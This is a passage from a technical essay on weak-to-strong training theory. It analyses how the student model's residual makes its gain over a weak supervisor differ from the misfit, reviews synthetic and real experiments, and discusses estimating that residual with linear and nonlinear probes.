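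Every input in this experiment has the same length, so neither capping nor normalising the features would change anything. Capping fixed the one-feature example, but it is not a general remedy. Least squares does even worse in this experiment, where with unlimited data it misclassifies all the penalizers, half of the examples, whether or not anyone flips the labels. The residual size is 0.57.

### A linear boundary without linear probabilities

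Random flips at a uniform rate do not move the boundary between yes and no, but they change the function the student fits. In the four-example problem, a 10% flip rate means that the noisy label is yes with probability 0.9 on every example. To match that probability, a logistic head would have to give every example a score of log 9, or about 2.2. At γ = 0.05, only the weights (44, 0) give the puller and the penalizers that score, but they give the large-margin example a score of 44, a nearly certain yes, so no head fits all four examples.

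The class of heads thus contains the right boundary but not the right probabilities for the noisy labels. Every head gets some probabilities wrong, and the one with the lowest training loss may put the boundary in the wrong place. The outlier example has the same problem without any noise, because a head that gives the common inputs a suitable score gives the outliers a score 100 times as large.

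In standard theory, minimising a suitable convex loss leads to the best possible classifier, but as Ben-David and colleagues point out, this holds only when the class contains that classifier or is rich enough to approximate it. Long and Servedio give a similar reason why their result does not contradict earlier proofs that boosting converges to the best classifier. A sufficiently flexible function can assign equally low confidence to all examples, whereas a linear one may have to choose between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss.

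Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes more from the linear class than from the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. They extend the negative result to losses that treat yes and no differently, where the minimiser can do even worse than a coin flip. They also give a boosting algorithm that minimises the same kinds of loss but can build other models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. With these, it learns the optimal predictor on Long and Servedio's data at any noise level below one half.

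In weak-to-strong training, however, a class rich enough to fit the noisy probabilities may also fit the supervisor's systematic errors.

### Losses that withstand random flips

Another response is to change the loss. In 2015, Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" loss, which is 1 minus the margin, with no floor at zero. When the length of the weight vector is limited, the weights that minimise this loss point in the same direction as the average of the label times the feature vector. Uniform random label flips shrink this average but do not change its direction, so the classifier stays the same.

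This makes the classifier robust to flips but not necessarily accurate. Long and Servedio (2021) give separable data in *The perils of being unhinged* on which it is wrong half the time even with true labels. A quarter of their examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all labelled yes. With γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last half a negative score. Minimizing the unhinged loss also gives the 1% accurate head in the outlier example, because the average there is −0.01. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has nevertheless given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

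Non-convex losses can limit the influence of a badly misclassified example. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental evidence that BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm that uses such a loss, tolerates randomly flipped labels. But training with a non-convex loss may not reach the minimum that the misfit theorems require. All of these methods are also designed for random flips, whereas a weak supervisor is likely to make similar mistakes on similar inputs.

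### What the cross-entropy theorem covers

The 2025 cross-entropy theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju requires realizability, and it also requires both the true probabilities and the supervisor's reported probabilities to be strictly between 0 and 1. A concept with certain answers is therefore only a limiting case. The supervisor can't report hard yes-or-no labels because they can make the reversed objective KL(s‖g) infinite.

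Their mixtures of logistic heads can fit some noisy labels that no single head can. When a linear rule is right on every input, the supervisor might report a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer. A mixture with weight 0.8 on a very confident correct head and 0.2 on a head that always outputs 0.5 gives the same probability. For a general flip rate η, the weights are 1 − 2η and 2η. A mixture can therefore put the boundary in the right place in the four-example problem, if the limit on the heads' confidence is loose enough and the non-convex training finds that mixture.

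Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to improve as the loss falls, but state that they have no theoretical guarantee. The example with the special group shows why. Suppose the true probability of the correct answer is 0.9 on every input, and the supervisor outputs 0.9 where it was right before and 0.1 where it was wrong. Heads on these two features already form a convex class that contains the target, so no mixture is needed.

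On the special group, the reversed objective averages the supervisor's log-odds, and the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.47. The student's average KL divergence from the target is 0.079 nats, compared with 0.176 for the supervisor, and the gain of 0.097 equals the misfit. But because 0.47 is below one half, the student picks the likelier answer on only 81% of inputs, while the supervisor does so on 90%.

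## What do experiments show about the residual's effect?

In synthetic experiments, the gain almost exactly equals the misfit. On real data, the misfit is usually larger than the gain, in one case by more than the student's entire error. The residual can explain some of this difference, but so can too little training data, and most published results do not separate the two.

### Synthetic networks

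Charikar and colleagues used a random five-layer neural network to turn 8 inputs into 16 features, and made each target a random linear function of those features. They then gave the student and the supervisor features of different quality.

| Setting | Student's features | Supervisor's features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true features | A two-layer network pretrained on ten related targets |
| Pretrained | An eight-layer network pretrained on the same targets | The same kind of two-layer network |
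| Perturbed | The true network, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every weight | The same, with noise of 0.05 |

For each of 100 new targets, they trained the supervisor's head on 2,000 true labels and the student's head on 2,000 weak labels, then measured gain and misfit on fresh inputs. They found that the gain was "more or less exactly the misfit" in all three settings, although only the first satisfies realizability. They saw the same pattern after passing the linear functions' outputs through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid, which makes the class of heads non-convex.

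Sampling error probably had little effect here, since the earlier formula for Gaussian features puts it at 0.8% of the misfit with 16 features and 2,000 weak labels. The second and third settings therefore mainly test the alignment term. If the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the residual, the earlier formula for the gain gives M − 2ε. Points close to the line of equality then suggest that the residual was small compared with the misfit, but they don't show that a larger residual would be harmless.

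In the perturbed setting, the student's weights have a fifth of the supervisor's noise, so its squared error from imperfect features should be about one twenty-fifth of the supervisor's. This rough estimate puts ε at about 4% of the supervisor's error and the expected shortfall at about 8%, which would be hard to see on a scatter plot.

### When the better model is the supervisor

Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles in the pretrained and perturbed settings, so that the model with better features labelled data for the one with worse features. The plots became mirror images of the originals, with the misfit now matching how much worse the student did than its supervisor instead of how much better.

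The exact formula predicts this reversal, because a nearly perfect supervisor gives a misfit of about ε and a gain of about −ε. The reversal is the clearest experimental evidence of the residual's effect, because the misfit correctly predicted the size of the change in both directions but not its sign.

The same thing happened without a deliberate swap. With the pretraining data cut from ten targets with 2,000 examples each to five targets with 250 each, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one. As the student, it lost accuracy by about the size of the misfit. So the larger model isn't always the stronger one in the sense the theorem requires.

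### Molecular data, where the bound fails

For real data, Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a language model pretrained on molecules, as the student. It has 12 layers and 768 features. The supervisors were much smaller versions with two layers, hidden sizes from 8 to 96 and only two epochs of pretraining. All the models predicted physical properties in three datasets (Lipop, ESOL and FreeSolv) using linear heads trained on frozen features.

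If the target is realizable and weak labels are unlimited, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The tables list both sides of this inequality for eight supervisors on each dataset, averaged over three splits of the data. The student's error exceeds this bound in all 24 rows.

| Dataset | Lowest predicted maximum | Student's actual error in that row | Excess over the maximum, across the eight supervisors | Rank correlation between predicted maximum and actual error |
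|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | −0.888 | 1.391 | 1.14 to 3.43 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | −0.159 | 4.997 | 0.09 to 6.53 | 0.57 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published tables. The predictions for ESOL and FreeSolv are negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible. The Lipop row uses the supervisor with hidden size 96. Its excess of 0.17 is more than three times the standard deviation of either number across the splits, so the choice of split is unlikely to explain it.

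The excess is not a measurement of the residual, because it also contains sampling error. Let e be the difference between the head that the student actually learned and the head that unlimited weak labels would give it. If we measure the misfit on fresh inputs, then for linear heads

excess = 2⟨q, r⟩ + 2 · (average of e²) − 2⟨e, Pf − s⟩.

The last term averages to zero if the fit is right on average. The sampling error then counts twice, as in the earlier example with 401 weak labels. For the Lipop row above, the alignment term and the sampling error add up to about 0.087, but we can't determine their separate values from the table.

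Sampling error could be large on ESOL and FreeSolv, which contain about 1,100 and 640 molecules. With 768 Gaussian features, least squares needs 1,537 weak labels before any gain is expected, even if the target is exactly linear. Only Lipop, with about 4,200 molecules, has enough, and it also has the smallest excesses relative to the student's error. The 1,537 threshold is only a rough guide, because these features are not Gaussian and gradient descent may stop before it reaches the least-squares solution.

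The tables give an upper bound on the residual. Every student is a linear head on the same MolBERT features, so the best possible linear head is at least as accurate as the best student. ε is therefore at most about 1.07 for Lipop, 1.39 for ESOL and 3.84 for FreeSolv. The tables give no lower bound, because sampling error alone might explain the excess.

### Choosing a supervisor despite the failure

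A bound that fails to predict the student's error can still be useful for ranking supervisors. On Lipop and ESOL, choosing the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit produced the best student. On FreeSolv, the same rule produced a student with an error of 5.00, while another supervisor's student had an error of 3.84.

However, picking the largest supervisor would have done as well. This picks the same supervisor on Lipop and ESOL, and gives an error of 4.78 on FreeSolv. The FreeSolv errors vary so much between splits that the difference from 5.00 means little, but these three datasets provide no evidence that using the misfit improves the choice.

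Li and Cai built a synthetic set of supervisors to test how far a supervisor's accuracy can diverge from its value as a teacher. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly across directions, but only 0.34 when the errors were concentrated in some directions. All of their experiments are synthetic, so they don't show whether real supervisors behave this way.

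### GPT-2 and image models

Charikar and colleagues also tested language models on two scoring tasks. A 110-million-parameter BERT student graded essays by English learners on six scales, and a 335-million-parameter student rated French reviews of public services. They report that the plots of gain against misfit largely follow the same trend as before.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran the corresponding experiments for classification. They used GPT-2 as the supervisor and its medium, large and XL versions as the students, on three question-answering datasets and one of product reviews. They trained the supervisor's head on half of the training data with true labels, then used it to label the other half. For each student, they trained a mixture of 100 logistic heads on frozen features, using the reversed KL objective and a penalty on the weights.

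Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students also disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower losses, as the theory suggests. Accuracy never fell as student size increased on three of the datasets, but it did on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two image datasets, with AlexNet as the supervisor, the student that disagreed more with the supervisor again had the lower loss and was also more accurate.

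However, the misfit in these experiments was consistently larger than the gain, so it correctly indicated an improvement but overstated its size. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to a failure of realizability, because heads trained on true labels still had a substantial test loss. That loss is weak evidence by itself. If the correct answer has a true probability of 0.9, even a model that assigns it exactly 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.33 nats.

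The limited number of heads explains some of the gap between misfit and gain. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju increased the number from 1 to 100, the gap shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The improvement levelled off, so adding more heads would probably not have closed the gap.

AlexNet (2012), BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) are old, small models. A more capable student may have a smaller residual but also a smaller misfit, so we can't tell from the GPT-2 results whether the residual has a larger or smaller effect in current models.

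### Replacing the truth with the best head

To test their explanation, Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model, which they had trained on true labels. They then measured how far the supervisor and the student were from those predictions. The gain measured this way agreed with the misfit much more closely.

For squared loss and linear heads, this agreement is automatic. Let h be any linear head on the student's features. If we use h in place of the target, the measured gain is

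average of (g − h)² − average of (s − h)² = M + 2⟨q, s − h⟩.

Both s and h lie in V, and q is orthogonal to V, so the last term is zero and the measured gain equals the misfit. This holds for a terrible head as well as the best one. In the running example, where the target is x + 0.1v and the student's only feature is x, the measured gain still equals the misfit when the target is replaced with −7x.

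| Supervisor | Misfit | Gain against the true target | Gain against the best head, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x + 0.5v | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1.3x − 0.5v | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| x + 0.1v | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the supervisor is perfect and the student is worse, but the substitution turns the student's shortfall into a gain of the same size.

For cross-entropy, the Pythagorean inequality has a similar consequence. If the class is convex and the student minimises the reversed objective exactly, the gain measured against any head in the class is at least the misfit. In the earlier example, the features carry no information and the supervisor predicts 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. If these are the true probabilities, the student outputs 0.786 everywhere and is worse than its supervisor by 0.067 nats. But measured against the best constant prediction,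 0.75, the student appears to be better than its supervisor by 0.067 nats, which is also the misfit.

Replacing the true target with the best head still helps with diagnosis. For squared loss, with linear heads and unlimited weak labels, the gain against the best head minus the gain against the true target is exactly 2⟨q, r⟩. With limited labels, the replacement removes the alignment term from the excess but generally leaves the sampling error. If the gap between misfit and gain closes, sampling error was probably not the main cause. The same comparison could help separate the alignment term from the sampling error on the molecular datasets, although the best head would be hard to find with so few molecules.

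A penalty on the weights complicates even the diagnosis. In the earlier example with the target x and a perfect supervisor, a penalty reduced the student to 0.5x and the true gain to −0.25. If the comparison model has the same penalty, it is also 0.5x, and the gain measured against it is 0.25, equal to the misfit. The gap closes completely even though the target is exactly linear in the features and the penalty caused the whole loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's student models had such a penalty, so a closed gap may mean only that the target lies outside the smaller class of heads that the penalty allows.

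Their evidence that the students improved on the supervisor comes from the original comparison, in which the students had lower losses on the true labels. Whatever residual those experiments had did not cancel the gain.

### A simulation with a known residual

Dong and colleagues describe their simulations in enough detail for readers to work out how large the residual was and why the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor when noise was low.

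The target is a random linear function of 300 independent Gaussian coordinates, with weights that shrink from the first coordinate to the last. The student uses the first 100. In the setting where the two models overlap least, the supervisor uses coordinates 91 to 290, so the two share ten. Averaged over random targets, the target's mean square is 0.000314 and the residual size is 0.000055.

The student's best head therefore misses about 17% of the target. This share is sizable, but the residual is tiny compared with the label noise, which had a variance of 0.01 in the main simulations. The supervisor's features include nearly all of the coordinates that the student's features lack, so the residual puts the student at a disadvantage, as it did in the role reversal.

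With unlimited weak labels, the expected errors follow from the standard formula for least squares. The table gives them in units of 0.0001.

| Noise variance | True labels for the supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 28.2 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.0004 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.0004 | 5,000 | 2.8 | 3.1 | −0.3 |

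With the same residual, the gain disappears at about 2,500 true labels at the lower noise level and about 37,000 at the higher one.

In this setting, the student can show a positive gain without learning much. It can learn only the ten shared coordinates, which make up less than 2% of the target's mean square. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 3.1 in the same units, lower than the student's error in the first row. Nearly all of the student's gain comes from not fitting the supervisor's noise.

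### Noise and overlap on real tasks

Dong and colleagues also trained linear heads to estimate people's ages from photographs. The student was CLIP, an image model with 768 features, and the supervisors were five ResNet image models. When they added random noise to the training ages, the student recovered a larger share of the gap between its supervisor and a ceiling model. The same happened when they randomly flipped labels in an image classification task and in a sentiment task, where they fine-tuned whole models of up to 110 million parameters.

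This supports the idea that students gain by removing noise, but it does not measure the residual. Even a head trained on all the true ages would have some test error, which would include both the residual and noise in the recorded ages.

Dong and colleagues also report that students recovered more of the gap when their features overlapped less with the supervisor's. But the measure of overlap used on the image tasks is doubtful. The features of two networks have no coordinates in common, so the researchers applied a random rotation before comparing them. The overlap of randomly rotated subspaces depends almost entirely on their dimensions, whatever information the features contain.

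The published numbers fit this explanation. A model's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions that contain nearly all the variation in its features. For all five supervisors in the age task, the reported overlap is within 0.2% of the product of the two models' intrinsic dimensions divided by the smaller of their feature counts. For ResNet18, this formula gives 443 × 194 / 512 = 167.9, and the reported overlap is 167.6. The comparison therefore shows that students did better with supervisors that have more features, but it doesn't show that they did better because the models relied on different information.

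According to Dong and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in extensive experiments that students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them. This correlation fits the theory, but we can't infer from it how much of the true concept the student dropped along with the supervisor's errors.

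## Can probe accuracy measure the size of the residual?

A developer who has true labels for some inputs can try to measure the residual by fitting a linear probe to those labels. However, the probe's error includes more than the residual, and researchers usually report it as accuracy, while the theorems use squared loss.

### What a probe's error contains

Suppose each true label equals the target f plus noise that averages to zero at every input and has variance σ². Let p be the probe fitted to n of these labels. On fresh inputs,

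held-out error = σ² + ε + average of (p − Pf)².

The last term is the estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of labels. The cross terms vanish because the noise averages to zero at each input and the residual is orthogonal to V, which contains p − Pf.

In statistics, *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes a similar split, dividing the error of the best linear fit into "nonlinearity" and "noise". *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that both are orthogonal to the features, so a linear fit alone can't separate them. These papers count everything that the features don't determine as noise. Here, any part of the target that depends on information missing from the features belongs to the residual, because relabelling the same input would give the same answer.

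Take a student with 1,000 Gaussian features, a residual of 0.05 and label noise of 0.10, and suppose the developer has 3,001 labels. Assume also that the residual is independent of the features. The probe then cannot distinguish it from noise, and the earlier formula for fitting cost applies with a total variance of 0.15:

estimation error = 0.15 × 1,000/(3,001 − 1,000 − 1) = 0.075.

The held-out error averages 0.225, four and a half times the residual. The training error is only 0.15 × 2,001/3,001, or about 0.100, because the probe has partly fitted the noise.

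| True labels | Training error | Residual plus noise | Estimation error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3,001 | 0.100 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 11,001 | 0.136 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.165 |
| 101,001 | 0.149 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.152 |

With more labels, both errors approach 0.15, and neither approaches 0.05.

### Held-out error is a safe bound, training error is not

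The held-out error is an upper bound on ε because the other two terms cannot be negative. The bound holds however well the developer trained the probe, since a weight penalty or an early stop cannot bring the probe closer to the target than the best head is.

The bound holds only if the probe is a linear function of the same activations that the student's head will use. Clipping the probe's predictions to the range of the labels makes it nonlinear and can bring its error below ε. The held-out inputs must also come from the distribution on which the student will work, and the developer must not have used them to choose among probes. Label errors must average to zero at each input, because a mistake that all annotators share changes the target, and the new target may be easier to fit. The bound applies to the error averaged over all inputs, which a finite sample can only estimate. With 1,000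 held-out labels and roughly Gaussian errors, the standard error in the example is about 0.01.

Training error cannot serve as a bound because least squares chooses the head that fits the training labels best. Its average training error is therefore at most that of Pf, which is ε + σ², or ε with noiseless labels. In the example, 1,100 noiseless labels would give a training error of about 0.0045 when the residual is 0.05, and 1,000 or fewer would give zero whatever the residual is.

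Collecting new labels for the training inputs does not solve the problem. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves that the average error of least squares on such labels is no higher than its average error on fresh inputs. If the labels are noiseless, the new labels are identical to the old ones.

The earlier guarantee requires ε to be below a quarter of the misfit, so the choice of error determines how large the misfit must be. With ε set to 0.0045, any misfit above 0.018 would be accepted, but the true residual requires a misfit above 0.20. Using the held-out error of 0.225 would require a misfit above 0.90, which is safe but rules out many cases in which the student is certain to gain.

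### Why accuracy converts badly

Suppose the student has one feature z, symmetric around zero, and the label is the sign of z. Every head with a positive slope is 100% accurate. The slope that minimises squared error is the average of |z| divided by the average of z², which leaves a residual of

ε = 1 − (average of |z|)² / (average of z²).

| Distribution of z | Accuracy of the best head | Residual size ε |
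|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | 100% | 0 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 100% | 0.25 |
| Gaussian | 100% | 0.36 |
| Two-sided exponential | 100% | 0.50 |

The label takes only two values, but a linear head's output keeps rising with z, so it undershoots the label near the boundary and overshoots it far away. The earlier outlier example, where a 99% accurate rule exists but ε is almost 1, is an extreme case.

These residuals are large enough to rule out the squared-loss guarantee. If a supervisor outputs only 1 and −1, its labels have a mean square of 1, and the misfit can't exceed that. The guarantee therefore requires ε to be below 0.25, and the uniform feature already fails. The student may still gain. If the supervisor flips 10% of the labels at random, the student's squared error is 0.28 against the supervisor's 0.40, and its accuracy is 100% against 90%. But the misfit is 0.52, so the guarantee would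 need a residual below 0.13. (With labels coded as 0 and 1, all these squared quantities are a quarter as large, so ε and the misfit must use the same coding.)

The residual also depends on the loss. In these examples, a logistic head with a steep enough slope brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so a concept can have a large residual under squared loss but almost none under cross-entropy.

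Probe accuracy gives a lower bound on the residual, ε. The best head under squared loss has an error rate of at most ε, so if no linear head is more than 90% accurate, ε is at least 0.10. Burns and colleagues' linear classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on their language tasks. If these were close to the best linear heads, the average residual was at least about 0.28.

AUROC, another common metric, has the same problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It equals 1 in every row of the table.

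### Isolating the noise with repeated labels

If two annotators label the same input independently, the target is the same for both and only the noise differs, so half the average squared difference between their labels estimates σ². In the example with 1,000 features, the average squared difference would be 0.20, giving a noise variance of 0.10.

Subtracting this from the held-out error lowers the upper bound on ε from 0.225 to 0.125. The remainder still includes the estimation error caused by the noise. Rosset and Tibshirani show how to subtract that error too, starting from leave-one-out error, which is the error in predicting each label with a model fitted to all the others. In the example, this leaves 0.075, which is the residual plus the estimation error caused by the residual. The method does not need Gaussian features, but it assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input.

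Under the Gaussian assumptions, multiplying the training error by n/(n − d), where d is the number of features, gives an unbiased estimate of ε + σ², here 0.15. Its standard error is about 0.005 if the residual is also Gaussian. With another 2,000 pairs of repeated labels to estimate the noise, the developer would put the residual at 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.006.

This is essentially a lack-of-fit test, which checks whether a model's errors are larger than noise can explain. It would easily detect the residual of 0.05. It would usually miss a residual of 0.005, which is about one standard error, yet a residual that size is enough to void the guarantee when the misfit is 0.02. With very many labels, the test rejects linearity even when the residual is too small to matter. The estimate of ε and its uncertainty are therefore more useful than knowing whether the test rejects linearity.

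The Gaussian formulas may also underestimate error when activations occasionally take extreme values. In simulations with heavy-tailed features, Rosset and Tibshirani found that noise added considerably more error than the formula predicts.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example in which the unpredictable part is known exactly. Small transformers combined the results of several noisy studies, and probes read out a quantity that the inputs only partly determine. On data like the training data, the probe explained 64% of this quantity's variance, while the best possible predictor would have explained 82%. After a change in the data, the figures were 40% and 47%. The unexplained share rose from 36% to 60%, but the gap between the probe and the best possible predictor shrank from 18 to 7 percentage points. Someone who attributed all of the probe's error to the features would have concluded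 that the features had become much worse.

### What a nonlinear probe adds

Another approach is to train a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), on the same features. If it predicts the target better than the best linear head, the concept must have a nonlinear part. Let h be the nonlinear probe's output. Its held-out error is σ² plus the average of (f − h)², while the best linear head's is σ² + ε, so

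best linear error − nonlinear error = ε − average of (f − h)² ≤ ε.

The noise cancels in the difference, which is a lower bound on the residual. This bound can be far below ε, because an MLP cannot recover information that the features omit and may not learn everything else from the available labels.

In practice the developer has a fitted linear probe rather than the best linear probe, so the bound can fail. In the example with 3,001 labels, the residual is independent of the features, so even the best nonlinear probe would have an error of 0.15. The fitted linear probe's error is 0.225. The difference of 0.075 is one and a half times the residual, and all of it is the linear probe's estimation error.

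Using the linear probe's training error restores the bound. For least squares, that error is at most ε + σ² on average, and the nonlinear probe's held-out error is at least σ², so the first minus the second is at most ε on average. In the example, this gives a lower bound of −0.05, which is correct but uninformative, because no function of the features can predict any of the residual.

Comparing the accuracies of linear and nonlinear probes can fail to detect the residual. When the label is the sign of a uniformly distributed feature, both probes are 100% accurate, but the nonlinear probe's squared error is lower by 0.25.

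### Fewer labels than features

Language models have thousands of features per layer, and true labels may be scarce. With fewer labels than features, least squares generally fits the training labels perfectly, so its training error can't be used to estimate the residual. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) shows that one can still estimate the error of the best linear head, even with too little data to find that head.

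Assume the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The best head's weight on each feature is then the average product of that feature and the label, and the sum of the squared weights is the part of the label's mean square that the head explains. To estimate this sum, take two different labelled inputs and multiply the product of their labels by the inner product of their feature vectors. The average over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the sum, and subtracting it from the mean squared label estimates ε + σ². Each weight is poorly determined, but much of the error averages out in the sum.

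The number of labels needed for a given precision grows only as the square root of the number of features. The theorem holds for any relationship between labels and features, provided their fourth moments are bounded, so it covers nonlinear targets and yes-or-no labels.

This method is still imprecise when the residual is small. The table gives the standard error for 1,000 Gaussian features when the labels have variance 1 and a linear head explains 0.85 of it.

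| True labels | Approximate standard error of the estimate of ε + σ² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 530 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 3,001 | 0.03 |

A few hundred labels can show whether a concept is mostly linear, but they cannot show that its residual is below 0.05. Once labels comfortably outnumber features, ordinary least squares is much more precise than the pairwise estimate, because it works directly with the small remainder instead of subtracting one large uncertain number from another. As given earlier, its standard error is about 0.005 with 3,001 labels.

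Real activations are correlated, so the developer must first rescale them using their covariance. This requires at least as many inputs as features, but the inputs can be unlabelled, and weak-to-strong training usually has plenty of those. If the covariance is unknown, the number of labels needed grows with the number of features, and this growth gets closer to proportional as the desired precision increases. Kong and Valiant warn that in that case the method misses signal in directions where the features hardly vary, and that real data often have substantial signal there.

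No comparable general method exists for accuracy. Kong and Valiant cite a proof that, for arbitrary labels, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some linear classifier is 99% accurate or none reaches 51%. Their estimator for classification assumes Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model.

### A nonlinear part that looks like noise

Suppose someone creates a residual by flipping a coin once for every possible input and recording the results. The residual is then a fixed function of the input. But in a sample where no input appears twice, the labels have the same distribution as they would with fresh coin flips, so no probe, test or estimator can distinguish the two cases. Labelling some inputs again would distinguish them, because the recorded results never change.

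Real concepts are not this irregular, but the same difficulty arises whenever the nonlinear part is too complex for the probes tried. The probes' errors then all level off at the same value, as they would if the labels were noisy. Labeling the same examples repeatedly would show that the noise is smaller than this value, but not whether the remainder is a complicated function of the features or depends on something the features omit. For a student with a linear head, both belong to the residual.

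Such a residual may do little harm, because it reduces the gain below the misfit only if the supervisor's labels partly reproduce it. A small model probably can't predict what well-trained probes on a larger model's features miss, but a human supervisor who knows a relevant fact might.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear probes disappeared when researchers changed what the probes were trained to predict. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, given only the list of moves so far. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while MLPs got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network with random weights, both kinds of probe had an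 error of at least 25%, so the MLP was not working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes predicted these labels almost perfectly.

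| Probe and target | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/opponent's/empty | – | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the product example in the first section. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when mt is 1 and white when mt is −1. So if the model stores m and t, colour has a large residual and ownership has none.

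Linear probes still reach about 75% on colour, but this requires little knowledge of the board. Garg found that a record of who last placed a disc on each square, ignoring later captures, correctly predicts 80% of squares.

Garg trained nonlinear probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work. Their advantage on colour was 15 percentage points, compared with about 24 for the probes that Nanda and colleagues reported. The model was the same, so the size of a measured gap also depends on how well the nonlinear probe is trained.

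For weak-to-strong training, this suggests changing the target concept before changing the student's features. A supervisor who knows whose turn it is can label discs by ownership as easily as by colour, but a linear student can learn only the ownership labels well.

### Gaps in recent language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find small accuracy gaps between linear and nonlinear probes. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text from the activations of six models. The accuracy of linear probes and MLPs differed by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy exceeded 90% in every layer after the embedding.

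*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared logistic regression with several nonlinear methods, including MLPs and boosted decision trees, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Logistic regression was often the best. But each probe had at most 1,024 training examples, and the activations of the main model, Gemma-2-9B, have 3,584 features. With so little data, a linear method may win even if the concept has a sizable nonlinear part, so these results are better evidence about which probe to use than about the size of ε.

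*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for truthfulness and reports that the MLP raised the AUROC on medical questions by 0.037 on average. The confidence intervals of the two probes overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions, and the paper concludes that the signal is mainly linear. But overlapping intervals do not show that the difference is zero, and the average gain may be real.

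*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on three models and on English, Hindi and mixed Hindi-English text. The MLP had the higher AUROC in 10 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030. In its worst comparison, it scored 0.699 and the linear probe scored 0.893. An MLP can represent nearly any linear function on a bounded range of inputs, so this deficit of 0.194 must come from training. Therefore, even when the two probes score about the same, the MLP may have learned a nonlinear part of the concept and lost the benefit to overfitting.

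Results also depend on the layer. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the text features of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations such as one object being to the left of another. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised the paper's score for spatial information only from 0.066 to 0.086, but the score reached 0.214 at one of the early layers. The paper concludes that the last layer has lost the relation, not just that it encodes the relation nonlinearly. A linear student using the last layer's features would have a large residual even though the two probes nearly agree.

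Some published gaps in probe accuracy do not give a lower bound on the residual. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) first subtracts each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels for each word, to correct for memorisation. This correction is sensible for studying what a model represents, but the gap that remains is no longer a lower bound. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trains its MLP to adjust activations before they pass through the model's own output layer. A large gap there may mean only that the output layer does not use the relevant direction, which a newly trained linear probe could still find.

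These results suggest that many concepts have little nonlinear structure that a small MLP can find with the available labels. They do not give a value of ε to compare with the misfit, because they are accuracies or similar scores rather than squared errors.

### Probes trained on weak labels or easy cases

A developer without true labels might fit the probe to the supervisor's labels instead. With enough of them, the probe becomes the student, and its squared error on fresh labels from the supervisor is the misfit M. M measures how far the supervisor's labels are from linear in the student's features, so it doesn't measure the residual, which is the target's distance from linear.

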